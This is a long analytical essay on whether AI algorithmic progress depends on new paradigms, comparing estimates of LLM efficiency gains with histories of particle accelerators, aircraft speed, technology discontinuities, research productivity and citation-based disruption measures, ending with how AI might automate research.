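A more basic limit is that compute-equivalent gain doesn't count innovations that make large models possible without reducing the compute small ones need. Patel and Han argue in Dwarkesh's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026) that making large models possible was the main value of most work on model design. Large training runs can become unstable or exhaust a chip's memory, and without the many small inventions that prevent this, nobody could have trained a transformer big enough to reach the 352-fold gain. The breakdown attributes to the transformer alone an advantage that also depended on those inventions. Hanson made much the same point about innovation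 in general in 2019, that big ideas usually need many small matching ones to work.

Patel and Han's own experiment covers 2019 to 2025, after the transformer had arrived. They trained seven generations of published model designs on seven generations of public data, using up to 10¹⁹ operations per run, and tested the resulting models on ten fairly easy sets of questions. Over the six years, better data gave a 12-fold gain (51% a year) and better designs gave a 3.7-fold gain (24% a year). These gains overlap, so together they came to about 15-fold (57% a year) rather than the 44-fold that multiplying them would give.

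This shows that people can make large gains without a new architecture. It doesn't contradict Gundlach and colleagues, who started from the LSTM and did no experiments on data. But Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering matters less for big models, which can train on mediocre text without much harm. Most of the datasets they used were also selected from the same scrape of the web, and there is a limit to how much developers can gain by repeatedly selecting from the same text.

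Estimates of the overall rate vary widely. The post from Epoch AI collects figures for pre-training that range from 3× to 20× a year, with error bars extending much further. One method measures how much less computing power a newer model used than an older one of similar ability. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and needed about a fifth of the computing power, so comparing them gives a yearly gain of 5¹², or over 200 million. The post's author guesses 10× a year once post-training is included, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2× and 50×.

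*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, which the researcher Steven Byrnes revised in February 2026, gives a much lower figure. He thinks improvements to the core learning method since 2018, other than the transformer itself, come to perhaps 10× in total, or about 30% a year. He quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who in 2025 guessed 4× a year. Amodei said that companies often find gains of about 1.2×, sometimes about 2×, and once in a while about 10×. Byrnes objects that 4× a year for seven years would be 16,000×, and suspects that Amodei counts some hardware improvements twice. Byrnes admits that he has never trained an LLM.

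Amodei's description is the nearest thing to an insider's account of how large the steps are, but it omits how often gains of each size occur. One 10× gain is worth about 13 compounded gains of 1.2×, so the small gains contribute more in total only if a company finds more than about 13 of them for every 10× gain.

### What each side may infer

Sceptics can conclude from these measurements that small improvements to model design add up slowly on their own. At 24% to 30% a year, a tenfold gain takes nine to eleven years. Developers have been getting the same effect in under two years by increasing computing power about fourfold a year. If growth in computing power stops before another large step arrives, better data would have to make up most of the difference.

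Optimists can reply that one large step kept producing gains for years. No architecture replaced the transformer between 2017 and 2023, yet its measured advantage kept growing because developers kept spending. On this evidence, AI doesn't need a steady supply of new paradigms as long as budgets rise. The evidence is also consistent with Toner's position, since she counts the transformer as one of the improvements made along the same branch. Gundlach and colleagues also left reasoning training out of their experiments, but they cite another estimate that it is equivalent to multiplying pre-training compute by 10. If that estimate is right, reasoning training was another large step within a decade of the transformer.

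Hanson said in 2019 that examples of big innovations that greatly improved a system could change his view. The transformer looks like one. But it gives less support to Yudkowsky's fear of a single team leaping ahead, because Google published the design and its competitors adopted it.

The dependence on scale also casts doubt on the constant-rate formula. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from August 2026, suggests that each increase in computing power opens up methods that were useless or hard to notice before. If nobody had invented the transformer until 2026, even a badly built one would beat an LSTM by so much that researchers could hardly miss it. Large steps would then become easier to find as computing budgets grow and harder to find if budgets stop growing. The post also cites two studies in which the advantage of mixture-of-experts designs grows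 with scale, reaching 7× in one and 20× in the other, compared with the constant 2× that Gundlach and colleagues assumed. Mixture-of-experts would then be another large step, though almost nobody counts it as a new paradigm.

Byrnes expects a new paradigm after LLMs. He reasons that if developers found only about 10× in core improvements after the transformer, they must have come close to its limits quickly, and they might do the same with a successor. This would support Alexander's claim that developers will exploit the next paradigm fast, though Byrnes considers the analogy weak evidence.

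None of this helps much in judging whether new paradigms will keep arriving, because both sides already agreed that the transformer was important. Comparing the methods of 2024 to 2029 with a good 2023 transformer at several scales would better separate the two views. Someone who expects progress from small steps should predict many modest gains that stay about the same size as models grow, while someone who expects new paradigms should predict at least one method whose advantage widens as models grow.

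## Whether other technologies found successors in time

Every method levels off eventually, and the trend it supported continues only if another method takes over. Alexander expects one to, and writes in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* that a new paradigm would most likely start "wherever LLMs stop working, going at the same rate". AI has changed methods too few times to test this, but other technologies offer many more cases.

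For a trend to continue as Alexander expects, a successor must be ready when the old method levels off, start near the level the old method reached, and improve about as fast. If it comes late, starts low or improves slowly, a forecaster who extended the trend will get the dates wrong even though the successor exists.

### Particle accelerators

Particle accelerators are a good example in support of Alexander's argument. Physicists have repeatedly redesigned them to drive particles to higher energies, measured in electronvolts (an MeV is a million electronvolts and a GeV is a billion).

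| Year | Machine | What was new | Energy per particle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1932 | Cyclotron, Berkeley | Repeated pushes at a fixed frequency | 1.2 MeV |
| 1946 | Synchrocyclotron, Berkeley | A varying frequency | 190 MeV |
| 1953 | Cosmotron, Brookhaven | A ring of magnets | 3.3 GeV |
| 1959 | Proton Synchrotron, CERN | Tighter focusing of the beam | 24 GeV |
| 1983 | Tevatron, Fermilab | Superconducting magnets | 512 GeV |
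| 2022 | Large Hadron Collider, CERN | A longer ring and stronger magnets | 6,800 GeV |

Most of these designs got round a known limit. A cyclotron pushes particles outwards along a spiral with an electric field that reverses at a fixed frequency. Near the speed of light, the particles fall behind, so the pushes come at the wrong moment. Hans Bethe and Morris Rose pointed this out in 1937. Vladimir Veksler in 1944 and Edwin McMillan in 1945 independently worked out how to keep the particles in step by changing the frequency. The main limit was then the cost of a magnet that covered the whole spiral, which physicists avoided by keeping the particles on a single ring.

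Particle accelerator technologies found successors, but energy grew more slowly after 1959. It rose tenfold about every six years from 1932 to 1959, and about every 26 years from 1959 to 2022. Someone who extended the earlier trend in 1959 would have expected accelerators to reach 6,800 GeV by the mid-1970s, almost 50 years before they did.

The slowdown looks smaller if a collider is rated by the beam energy needed to produce the same collisions with a stationary target. When a particle hits a stationary target, most of its energy goes into carrying the debris forward, while two beams that collide head-on lose almost none this way. To match the Large Hadron Collider's collisions with a stationary target, physicists would need a beam of about 100 million GeV. If that figure replaces the 6,800 GeV in the table, energy has risen tenfold every nine or ten years since 1959. Whether the trend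 continued therefore depends partly on which energy a forecaster meant.

Money affected the pace too. Physicists had begun building a successor, the Superconducting Super Collider, which would have reached 20,000 GeV per particle, but the US Congress cancelled it in 1993 because it judged the cost too high.

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), a study of historical technology trends, lists no jump in particle accelerator energy worth more than ten years of earlier progress. It also lists none in telecommunications between 1840 and 2015, measured by a link's data rate multiplied by its length. Engineers went from the telegraph to optical fibre in that time without a visible break in the trend.

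### Aircraft that stopped getting faster

Propellers lose efficiency as their tips approach the speed of sound. A propeller-driven German Messerschmitt set the last pre-war speed record in 1939, at 469 mph. The first jet aircraft flew later that year and was slower, but by 1945 a British jet had reached 606 mph. Jets passed 1,100 mph in 1956 and 2,000 mph in 1965.

Jets arrived in time because engineers had started on them early. Frank Whittle applied for his British patent in 1930, when propeller aircraft were still improving fast. This poses a problem for Alexander's argument that AI companies will leave unproven methods alone until scaling stops working. If they do, a successor may be as immature then as jets would have been if work on them had begun only in 1939.

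An American SR-71 set an air speed record of 2,193 mph on 28 July 1976, only 6% above the 1965 record, and no aircraft with air-breathing engines has officially beaten it since. If the record had kept rising by 16 mph a year, the rate AI Impacts gives for the period before 1956, it would now be about 3,000 mph.

Alexander uses aircraft speed as an example in his Astral Codex Ten post on sigmoids. He describes three or four generations of engine, the last of which reached its limit at about 3,500 km/h, and says there wasn't the economic or regulatory will to develop anything better. The history of the X-15 rocket plane supports him. It reached 4,520 mph (about 7,270 km/h) in 1967, nine years before the SR-71's record, but a bomber had to carry it into the air and it burned its fuel in minutes, so it was no use as an ordinary aircraft.

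Armed forces had also found something faster than aircraft, the intercontinental ballistic missile. The Soviet Union tested the first one in 1957, and it cut the time for sending a weapon from Moscow to New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes. The speed of military payloads had therefore increased sharply long before the airspeed record stalled. Passengers got no such successor, and their fastest Atlantic crossings have been slower since Concorde retired in 2003.

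The analogy with AI is therefore weaker than the flat line suggests. Few customers needed a 3,000 mph aircraft, but a company whose LLMs had stopped improving would still have customers who wanted something better. Sceptics can reply that a successor also needs investors, who might take a stall as proof that AI had been oversold. The two sides could quantify their disagreement by forecasting how much AI companies would still spend on research two years after scaling stopped working.

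### Thirty-six technologies in seven markets

Single cases can't show which outcome is usual. Sood and Tellis (2010), in *Demystifying Disruption*, collected data on every technology that companies had ever sold in seven markets: electrical lighting, data transfer, computer memory, printers, monitors, music recording and painkillers. The data covered 36 technologies and 1,942 technology-years. They treated two products as different technologies only if they relied on different scientific principles, as incandescent bulbs and LEDs do. By that standard, the LSTM and the transformer might well be one technology, so the results are more relevant to a change as large as the one Marcus wants than to the next improvement in network design.

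Sood and Tellis found that most of the technologies they studied went for years without improving and then improved a lot at once. This differs from the popular idea that each technology follows an S-curve, with slow progress, then fast progress, then a levelling off near its limit. Gas-discharge lamps stagnated for so long that arc-discharge lamps overtook them, but after almost 20 years gas-discharge lamps improved enough to retake the lead.

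*Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012) builds a forecasting model from this pattern of steps and waits. In tests on 25 technologies from six markets, the model predicted performance better than smooth curves did, including S-curves and the steady doubling of Moore's law. Technologies with long waits between steps also tended to keep improving in large steps.

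This makes it hard to say at the time whether LLMs have "stopped working", because a flat year or two could be the end of the method or a pause before its next advance. Another possible outcome, which Alexander and his critics both tend to leave out, is that the old method stalls for a while and then recovers without a successor.

Sood and Tellis compared each new technology with the best existing one when it went on sale. Their percentages imply that 17 of the 36 new technologies performed worse at first and 19 performed better. LED lighting, which RCA introduced in 1971, was one of the 17, and it took until the 2010s to displace older lamps. About 15 of the 17 also cost more than the existing technology. So a new AI paradigm could easily be both worse and more expensive than LLMs at first, and companies would need some reason other than sales to keep developing it.

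A new paradigm that starts out weak needn't interrupt the trend. A commenter on *Foom and Doom 1*, an essay about sudden jumps in AI ability, argues that a weaker version of any new paradigm will come before the full one, and that developers may combine it with LLMs. Performance could then rise fairly smoothly while the new part gradually took over from the LLM. This is plausible because software is easier to combine than lamps are. But developers would have no reason to combine the early version with LLMs unless it added something they lack.

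About 20 of the 36 technologies, or 55%, eventually overtook the leader on their market's main measure of performance. The chance that a technology that levels off finds a successor could be higher than this, because the seven markets had about five technologies each and one successful challenger is enough to continue a trend. It could also be lower, because Sood and Tellis chose only markets with at least two technologies, which excluded any market whose first technology levelled off and was never replaced. Their sample therefore provides good evidence about challengers but can't show how often a stalled technology goes without one.

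How fast a successor takes over depends on its own quality and on the ecosystems around the competing technologies. Knowledge at Wharton's *What Makes Emerging Technologies Click* describes research by Rahul Kapoor and Ron Adner, who studied these ecosystems as well as the technologies themselves. In AI, the ecosystem includes the chips, programming tools and data collections that companies have built around the transformer, and a very different successor might not be able to use them.

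### How AI Impacts measured jumps

AI Impacts studied a related question, how often progress on a technology jumps ahead of its trend. It called such a jump a discontinuity and measured it by how many years of progress at the old rate it skipped. Suppose a measure had been rising by 2 units a year and stood at 600 five years ago. If a new machine now reaches 800, the gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate. It took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

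*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) covers 38 trends in 21 case studies. It identifies 88 substantial jumps, meaning jumps worth at least ten years of progress, and 39 of these were worth at least a century. Many occurred in trends too irregular to predict. Excluding those leaves ten events that clearly caused a jump of a century or more in at least one trend. The paper suggests reasons for most of them.

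| Event | What jumped | Years | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 | Start of a century of pyramid building |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Message speed | 2,085 | New method |
| *Great Eastern*, 1850s | Ship size | About 400 | One engineer's ambition |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Message speed | 1,335 | A working cable after years of failure |
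| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 | Germany wanted to frighten Parisians |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed across the Atlantic | 351 | Aircraft gained enough range |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Bridge span | Over 100 | New design theory, valuable crossing |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power by weight | About 7,000 | New physics and huge spending |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed across the Atlantic | About 500 | Rockets gained enough range |
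| YBCO superconductor, 1987 | Working temperature | 140 | New class of materials |

Of the 38 trends, 12 (32%) contained at least one large, clear jump. This share isn't a reliable base rate, because AI Impacts looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps and even offered a bounty for suggestions. Its researchers describe the result as a loose upper bound on how often similar technologies jump. The number of jumps per year isn't much more useful, because it depends on how many centuries of poor early data are included.

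The size of a jump also depends on which curve the researchers thought the trend followed. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, which is 400 years of progress if ships were growing linearly or exponentially. But naval ships had been growing faster and faster, roughly along a hyperbola, and against that curve the ship was only 11 to 13 years early.

Measuring jumps in years of progress is a particular problem for AI because its trends are so steep. If METR's time horizon doubles every seven months, ten years of progress is about 17 doublings, or a factor of roughly 140,000. A new method that lengthened the horizon tenfold overnight would astonish researchers, yet it would count as a jump of only about two years. Forecasters who look for a "substantial discontinuity" in AI by this standard will probably not find one, even if researchers make a major discovery.

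### A jump is not a new paradigm

The jet engine was a new basic method by almost any definition, but the airspeed record did not jump much when it arrived. Between 1903 and 1976, the record made only one jump equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate. That came in 1956, when the Fairey Delta 2, a British jet, broke a record set by another jet. In 2012, the deep learning network AlexNet cut the error rate in a well-known image recognition contest from about 26% to 16%. AI Impacts did not find a ten-year jump there either, though it had only two earlier years of results for comparison.

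Jumps can also happen without a new paradigm. The *Great Eastern* was mostly a very large version of what shipbuilders already knew how to make. Its owners never filled its holds, it lost money for years, and about forty years passed before anyone built a larger ship. The Paris Gun sent shells 25 miles up when the previous record was about one mile, but it was still a gun. Grace suggests that such a weapon may have been feasible for some time before anyone wanted one. An AI company could produce a similar jump by spending a hundred times as much as its competitors on a single LLM, and forecasters would learn something about budgets from it but very little about new methods.

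Both transatlantic flight and the missile involved a threshold. In 1903 the Wright brothers' aircraft could fly at about 30 mph, roughly as fast as the quickest ocean liners of 1909, but it couldn't cross an ocean. Aircraft then improved steadily in speed and range, but this didn't affect the Atlantic record until 1919, when one could make the whole crossing at about four times the speed of a liner. Grace argues that people who followed the separate trends could have predicted the missile's jump. The same approach might work in AI, where forecasters could look for methods that still perform worse than LLMs but are improving faster, and estimate when they will catch up.

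Superconductors come closest to Alexander's description of a new paradigm. These materials carry electricity without resistance when cold enough, and physicists took the leading theory to mean that none could work above about 30 kelvin. In 1986, researchers found a new kind that worked at about that temperature, near the highest temperature the old kind had reached. A year later, a related material worked above 90 kelvin.

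But the rate changed completely, and Grace thinks a change in rate often explains a jump. AI Impacts gives figures for four cases in which progress sped up around the time a new technology or record-breaking machine appeared.

| Case | Rate before | Rate after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printing press and book production | Doubling in 104 years | Doubling in 43 years | 2.4 |
| Fairey Delta 2 and airspeed | 16 mph a year | 129 mph a year | 8 |
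| YBCO and superconductors | 0.41 kelvin a year | 5.7 kelvin a year | 14 |
| Jet-propelled cars and land speed | 1.8 mph a year | 164 mph a year | 91 |

All four sped up, which isn't surprising in a study that looked for sudden progress. The rate of progress in accelerators, by contrast, slowed down. Alexander could reasonably answer that the old rate is a sensible middle guess if a successor may be faster or slower. But he would then have to be much less certain about dates after a change of method than before it. A forecast that just extends the LLM trend to AGI leaves out that uncertainty.

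### Sempere's broader sample

The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid AI Impacts' selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list of histories of technology, including aviation, furniture, condoms and roller coasters. The editors who wrote those articles presumably weren't thinking about discontinuities. Sempere read about each technology and judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have, and 18 probably didn't. He classed 12 of the discontinuities as big, a rate of 24% across the 50 technologies.

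That figure isn't comparable with AI Impacts' 32%, because Sempere relied on his own judgement and didn't require numerical data. To make the two more comparable, he assumed that about a third of his big discontinuities would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which left 4 in 50, or 8%.

A researcher from AI Impacts replied that the estimate seemed reasonable but might be too high. AI Impacts had studied eight of the subjects on Sempere's list. Sempere had classed seven of them as plausibly big discontinuities, and AI Impacts had found a large, clear jump in three of the eight. Three out of seven is more than a third, so this evidence suggests that Sempere's discount was, if anything, too severe. The researcher's more serious objection was that subjects such as robotics contain dozens of separate technologies. A jump in any one of them would count for the whole subject, so the rate for a single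 technology must be lower. The researcher added that AI may also be a broad subject, in which case the higher rate could be right.

Sempere then divided his list into broad and narrow subjects and found big discontinuities in 24% of each. If breadth mattered as much as the objection implies, the percentage should have been higher for the broad group. But there were only 12 big discontinuities in total, so the comparison could easily miss a real difference.

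Sempere also found that the first big discontinuity took 88 years on average, or about 1% a year, counting from 1750 or the start of the technology, whichever was later, and leaving out printing. For AI, he guessed a 30% chance that a large, clear jump would ever happen and, if so, a 2% chance each year, though he admitted that he had no principled method for the adjustment. Together, his guesses give about a 5% chance within ten years. Even the lowest estimate from AI's own history gave a 12% chance of a new paradigm within three years. Most new paradigms, like the jet engine, don't cause a jump equal to a century of progress, so using Sempere's figure as the chance of a new paradigm would greatly understate it.

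### The study that is missing

None of this research shows how often a technology that has levelled off gets a successor, or how long the successor takes to arrive. A study could measure both by starting with a list made for another purpose, such as the contents of an engineering handbook from 1950. The researchers would pick 100 technologies at random and judge each by the measure of performance that engineers cared about at the time. If they chose the measure later, they could pick one on which a successor happened to do well.

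Researchers would also need a rule for dating a plateau. They might date it to when a technology's growth over ten years falls below a quarter of its rate in the previous ten. For each plateau, they would record whether the old technology recovered, a new one took over, or neither had happened yet. Cases with no successor have to stay in the data as waits that haven't ended, just as medical researchers include patients who are still alive when a trial ends. Dropping them would make successors seem to arrive much faster than they do.

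For each successor, the researchers would record its starting level, its later rate of improvement, and whether anyone was working on it before the plateau. The last of these would test whether methods that people start working on only after a plateau take longer to mature. The researchers should also record spending and demand, so that forecasters could set aside cases like airspeed, where buyers lost interest. People who don't know what happened after each plateau should date it, using only the data up to that point.

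A sample of this size would be enough to distinguish strong versions of the two views. Suppose 50 of the 100 technologies levelled off, and optimists expected 70% of those 50 to have a successor within ten years while sceptics expected 30%. Optimists would predict about 35 successors and sceptics about 15, and chance alone would rarely change either number by more than six or seven.

Forecasters would still have to decide how to apply the answer to AI, where ten years is a very long time. They could measure each wait by how many doublings would have fit into it at the field's old rate. A ten-year wait in a field that used to double every five years would then count as two doublings, or 14 months at METR's seven-month pace.

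## Whether breakthroughs are getting harder to find, and whether AI can find them

A waiting time says nothing about how many people were searching. If a field finds one new paradigm a decade with 1,000 researchers and still finds one a decade with 100,000, its arrival rate hasn't changed, but each researcher has become a hundredth as productive. It therefore helps to split the rate in two:

arrival rate = research effort × research productivity

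Optimists point to the effort going into AI, in money and people, while sceptics say that research is becoming less productive because the easy discoveries are gone. If both are right, the forecast depends on whether effort grows faster than productivity falls. The invented case below assumes that new paradigms now arrive once a decade on average and that research productivity halves every ten years.

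| Research effort | At least one within 10 years | At least one within 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 5 years | 76% | Over 99% |
| Doubles every 10 years | 63% | 95% |
| Stays flat | 51% | 72% |

If effort stays flat, the expected number of new paradigms over all future time is only 1.4, so there is a 24% chance that none ever arrives. Even in this pessimistic case, there is about a 50% chance that at least one arrives within ten years.

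### Chips, crops and the whole economy

The best-known evidence that research productivity falls comes from economics. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) defines research productivity as the growth rate of whatever researchers are trying to improve, divided by the effective number of researchers. The effective number of researchers is research spending divided by the wages of highly educated workers.

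Bloom and colleagues' main example is Moore's law. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, a steady 35% a year. Over that period, the effective number of researchers at chip companies and their equipment suppliers rose 18-fold. If 18 times as many people produce the same growth rate, each is an eighteenth as productive. Other ways of adding up the industry's spending give declines of between 8-fold and 26-fold. Counting Intel alone gives 347-fold, but Intel was tiny in 1971. Bloom and colleagues kept the 18-fold figure in the version that the *American Economic Review* published in 2020.

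The table shows some of their other cases. The corn and wheat rows count only research on better seeds.

| What researchers improved | Period | Research effort | Research productivity | Time to halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip density | 1971–2014 | Rose 18-fold | Fell 18-fold | 10 years |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | Rose 23-fold | Fell 52-fold | 7 years |
| Wheat yields | 1969–2009 | Rose 6-fold | Fell 12-fold | 11 years |
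| Cotton yields, including crop protection | 1969–2009 | Rose 1.7-fold | Rose 1.7-fold | Did not fall |
| US economy | 1930s–2000s | Rose 23-fold | Fell 41-fold | 13 years |

Research productivity also fell in more than 85% of the listed companies studied. Cotton is a rare exception, but productivity fell there too if only seed research is counted.

Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to measuring progress by percentage growth. After 25 doublings, chips were about 32 million times as dense as in the early 1970s. The next doubling would add another 32 million times the original density, so it is hardly surprising that it would take more people than the first. Bloom and his co-authors partly concede the point, writing that a more accurate title might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" The objection matters for AI because AGI is a fixed target, which researchers could reach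 even if their percentage gains shrank every year.

A falling productivity figure also doesn't mean that each discovery makes the next one much harder. Bloom and colleagues describe the process with the formula

growth rate of A = α × A^(−β) × S

where A is the level of the technology, S is research effort, α is a constant, and β measures how fast returns diminish. For chips, β is only 0.2, so each doubling of density makes researchers about 13% less productive. For the US economy it is 3.4, and each doubling makes them about a tenth as productive. Research productivity in chips fell quickly because there were so many doublings.

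By the same formula, if research effort stopped growing, a growth rate that starts at g would fall to g/(1 + βgt) after t years. After a decade with no increase in researchers, chip density would still have been growing by 21% a year. A forecaster who learns that AI companies need ever more staff for the same yearly gain would therefore need to know how steeply returns diminish (β) before predicting a stall.

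Most of these results each concern improvements to a single product, so it is harder to say what they mean for new paradigms. Each product might get harder to improve while people keep inventing new ones, as they did with steam, electricity and semiconductors. Bloom and his co-authors tested this by looking at the whole economy, where new products should contribute to growth, and found that research productivity had fallen there too.

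Bloom and his co-authors acknowledge that inventing new products may not have become harder. All the added research might have gone into improving existing products, while a constant number of people invented new ones at a constant rate. They think this unlikely across an economy whose population is growing. It is more plausible in AI, where companies have a strong reason to spend each extra dollar on the language models they already sell. In that case, research into alternatives might be as productive as ever but receive little of the new money. Bloom's team also found that productivity in some cancer research rose from 1975 to the mid-1980s before it fell, so research in a young field may get easier for a while.

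### Whether new work still replaces old work

Some researchers have tried to measure breakthroughs directly, from the way later papers cite a discovery. If people cite a new paper and stop citing the work it built on, it has probably replaced that work. If they cite both, it has probably added to it. The disruption index turns this into a number:

disruption = (F − B)/(F + B + R)

F is the number of later papers that cite the new paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite both, and R is the number that cite only the references. The index runs from −1 for work that purely consolidates to 1 for work that purely disrupts.

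Suppose 20 later papers cite a new paper, its references, or both. Six cite only the new paper, two cite both, and twelve cite only the references. The index is (6 − 2)/20, or 0.2. If two cited only the new paper and six cited both, the index would be −0.2.

In *The Disruption Index Measures Displacement Between a Paper and Its Most Cited Reference* (2025), Lin, Li and Wu report that Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.96 on the index, while a 1999 Human Genome Project paper with similarly high citations scores −0.017. When Wu and others asked 20 scholars to name disruptive and consolidating papers in their fields, the index agreed well with their choices. But Lin and colleagues argue that it measures relative innovation, mainly whether a paper displaces its own most-cited reference. A paper could start a new line of research and still score near zero if people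 kept citing a famous predecessor.

In 2023, Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in *Nature* that the average disruptiveness score had fallen for decades across 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. *The decline of disruptive science and technology* (2021), an early version of the study, reported that the score fell fastest in the earlier years of the data and that the decline for patents seemed to level off between 2000 and 2005.

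*Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (Holst, Algaba and colleagues, 2024) attributes much of this to missing data. If the new paper's reference list in the example above were missing from the database, no papers would be recorded as citing its references, so B and R would both be zero. All eight papers that cite the new paper would count towards F, and its score would rise from 0.2 to 1. If old records are more likely to lack references, old papers will look more disruptive than they were.

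A bug in plotting software had left 972,161 papers and 142,362 patents with a score of exactly 1 out of the published histograms, although the averages included them. When Holst and colleagues removed these papers and patents, the decline almost vanished for papers and shrank for patents. They also checked the original documents for 100 papers and 100 patents that their databases listed with a score of 1 and no references, and found that 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents did have references.

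The original team replied in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (Park, Leahey and Funk, 2025). The critics had checked papers in a different database, where the share of works without references was nearly three times as large. It included obituaries, book reviews and 456 *For Dummies* guides. The database used in the 2023 study contained only 48 of the 100 papers in the critics' sample, and it had recorded references for 45 of those 48. When all works without references were removed, the average paper's disruptiveness still fell by 15.5 percentile points between 1945 and 2010.

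Part of this conflict may arise because most papers score so close to zero that a tiny change can move one past millions of others. Rankings can therefore fall a long way while the average score hardly moves. The two teams also disagree about regressions. Holst and his co-authors say the decline in papers' scores disappears once they control for missing references. Park and colleagues ran the same model on their own data and found a drop of 0.082, close to the gap between an average paper and one that won a Nobel Prize. The average probably did fall, but by less than the 2023 curves suggested.

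Park and his co-authors have since helped to compile an inventory of 105 studies, published in *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Most of the studies report a decline. They include studies of legal cases, mobile phones and Brazilian music, some of which don't use citations and so can't be affected by missing references. But many of the 105 use the same few databases, so their findings aren't all independent. The inventory even counts the critique by Holst and his co-authors as evidence of a decline, because of a table in the critique's supplement.

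The arrival rate depends less on average disruptiveness than on the number of highly disruptive works, which the 2023 study found to be roughly stable. Wu and colleagues report that another team found the same across 41 million papers over six decades. If the number of papers grew enormously while the number of breakthroughs stayed level, productivity fell about as fast as effort rose. Alexander assumes this when he says that growing numbers of researchers usually keep the time between advances constant. The stable count may be somewhat unreliable, though, because papers with missing references also look highly disruptive.

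### How concentrated AI research has become

Adding researchers could make a new paradigm harder to establish. In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (2021), Johan Chu and James Evans studied 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers. In fields that publish more papers each year, the most-cited papers tend to keep their lead, and new ones are less likely to join them. Chu and Evans suggest that because nobody can read everything, researchers fall back on work that everyone already knows, and a paper that departs from it struggles to get enough attention at one time. If they are right, the growth in research effort has caused some of the fall in research productivity.

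AI is now such a field. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025* counted about 102,000 AI publications in 2013 and 242,000 in 2023, a pace that doubles the number roughly every eight years. If effort grew at that pace and research productivity halved every 10 to 13 years, as it did for chips and the US economy, the arrival rate would double only every 20 to 40 years, so it would be close to constant over the next decade. But publications are a poor measure of effort because they leave out what companies keep secret and count a routine application as much as a new architecture.

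What those researchers work on also matters. In *A narrowing of AI research?* (2020), Klinger and colleagues measured the range of topics in AI preprints and found that it had stopped growing in recent years. Research that involved companies covered a narrower range than academic research, had more influence, and leaned towards deep learning methods that need a lot of data and computing power. Work on alternatives to the leading method can shrink even while the field grows. As an invented example, if total effort tripled while the share spent on alternatives fell from 40% to 10%, effort on alternatives would drop by a quarter.

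In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024), Koch and Peterson trace this concentration to benchmarks. After funding for AI collapsed in the 1980s, the US government pushed the field towards tasks on which it could score progress. Scores made it easy to see who was ahead and helped newcomers contribute quickly. They also discouraged people from working on methods that would score badly for years. But Koch and Peterson acknowledge that the approach succeeded, which counts against the common belief that a field needs broad, undirected exploration to advance.

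The evidence is mixed on whether AI research is becoming less disruptive. According to the inventory, a study of 646,100 AI papers found that their average disruptiveness fell until 2014, then rose sharply as deep learning took hold. A study of AI patents from 1976 to 2020 found that disruptiveness declined in nearly all subfields over the last two decades. A study of 143,000 AI researchers found that those who moved from universities to companies later produced less disruptive work.

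The index's rise after 2014 is evidence that a large and growing field can change direction, contrary to the strongest reading of Chu and Evans. But it is little help in predicting the next change, because scores rise after researchers have adopted a new method and stopped citing the older work. In 2010, the index had been falling for decades and showed no sign of deep learning.

### What AI systems would add to the search

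AI could make new paradigms arrive more often by doing research itself, but this depends on whether it can originate methods and not only improve known ones. A researcher who tunes a language model has a target, a baseline and a score within days. Someone looking for a new paradigm may have none of these. Sood and Tellis found that almost half of the new technologies in their study initially performed worse than the existing leader, so an AI system that discards whatever lowers the score would have rejected them.

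Companies report rapid growth in the first kind of work. In a September 2026 post about measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise this work. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the figure depends on how well Claude judges its own contributions. Since the company's business is language models, the share could rise to 90% without Claude ever proposing an alternative to them.

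A model in the economist Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) can be used to work out what such a share would mean. The benefit depends on the share of research tasks that AI can do, how productive it is at them, and how much the remaining tasks limit overall progress. With a fixed budget, money that AI saves on its own tasks goes to the tasks that still need people. The table applies Jones's formula to the most favourable case, in which AI does its share of the work instantly and for free. The strict column assumes that nothing can make up for a shortfall in any task. The looser column assumes that extra work on some tasks can partly make up for less on others (θ = −1 in his notation).

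| Share of tasks AI does | Speed-up, strict bottlenecks | Speed-up, looser bottlenecks |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.4 times | 1.8 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times |

So even if Anthropic's 26% meant that Claude did those tasks perfectly without help, research would be less than twice as fast. The gains become very large only when little is left for people to do. Jones's model covers research in general, and applying it to paradigms raises the question of whether the scarce step is having the idea or testing it.

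Automating the rest of research will help only a little if ideas are scarce and AI can't supply them. But AI could matter a great deal without being original if testing is the scarce step, as Alexander's claim that suitable proposals already exist implies. A thousand competent AI engineers could try many neglected proposals at once, provided they had enough computing power. People who think no existing proposal is good enough should expect much less from the same engineers.

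The little direct evidence suggests that AI is better at the engineering part of research than at the rest. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished projects. The agents did all of the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. A further run on one of the projects, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, ended much the same way.

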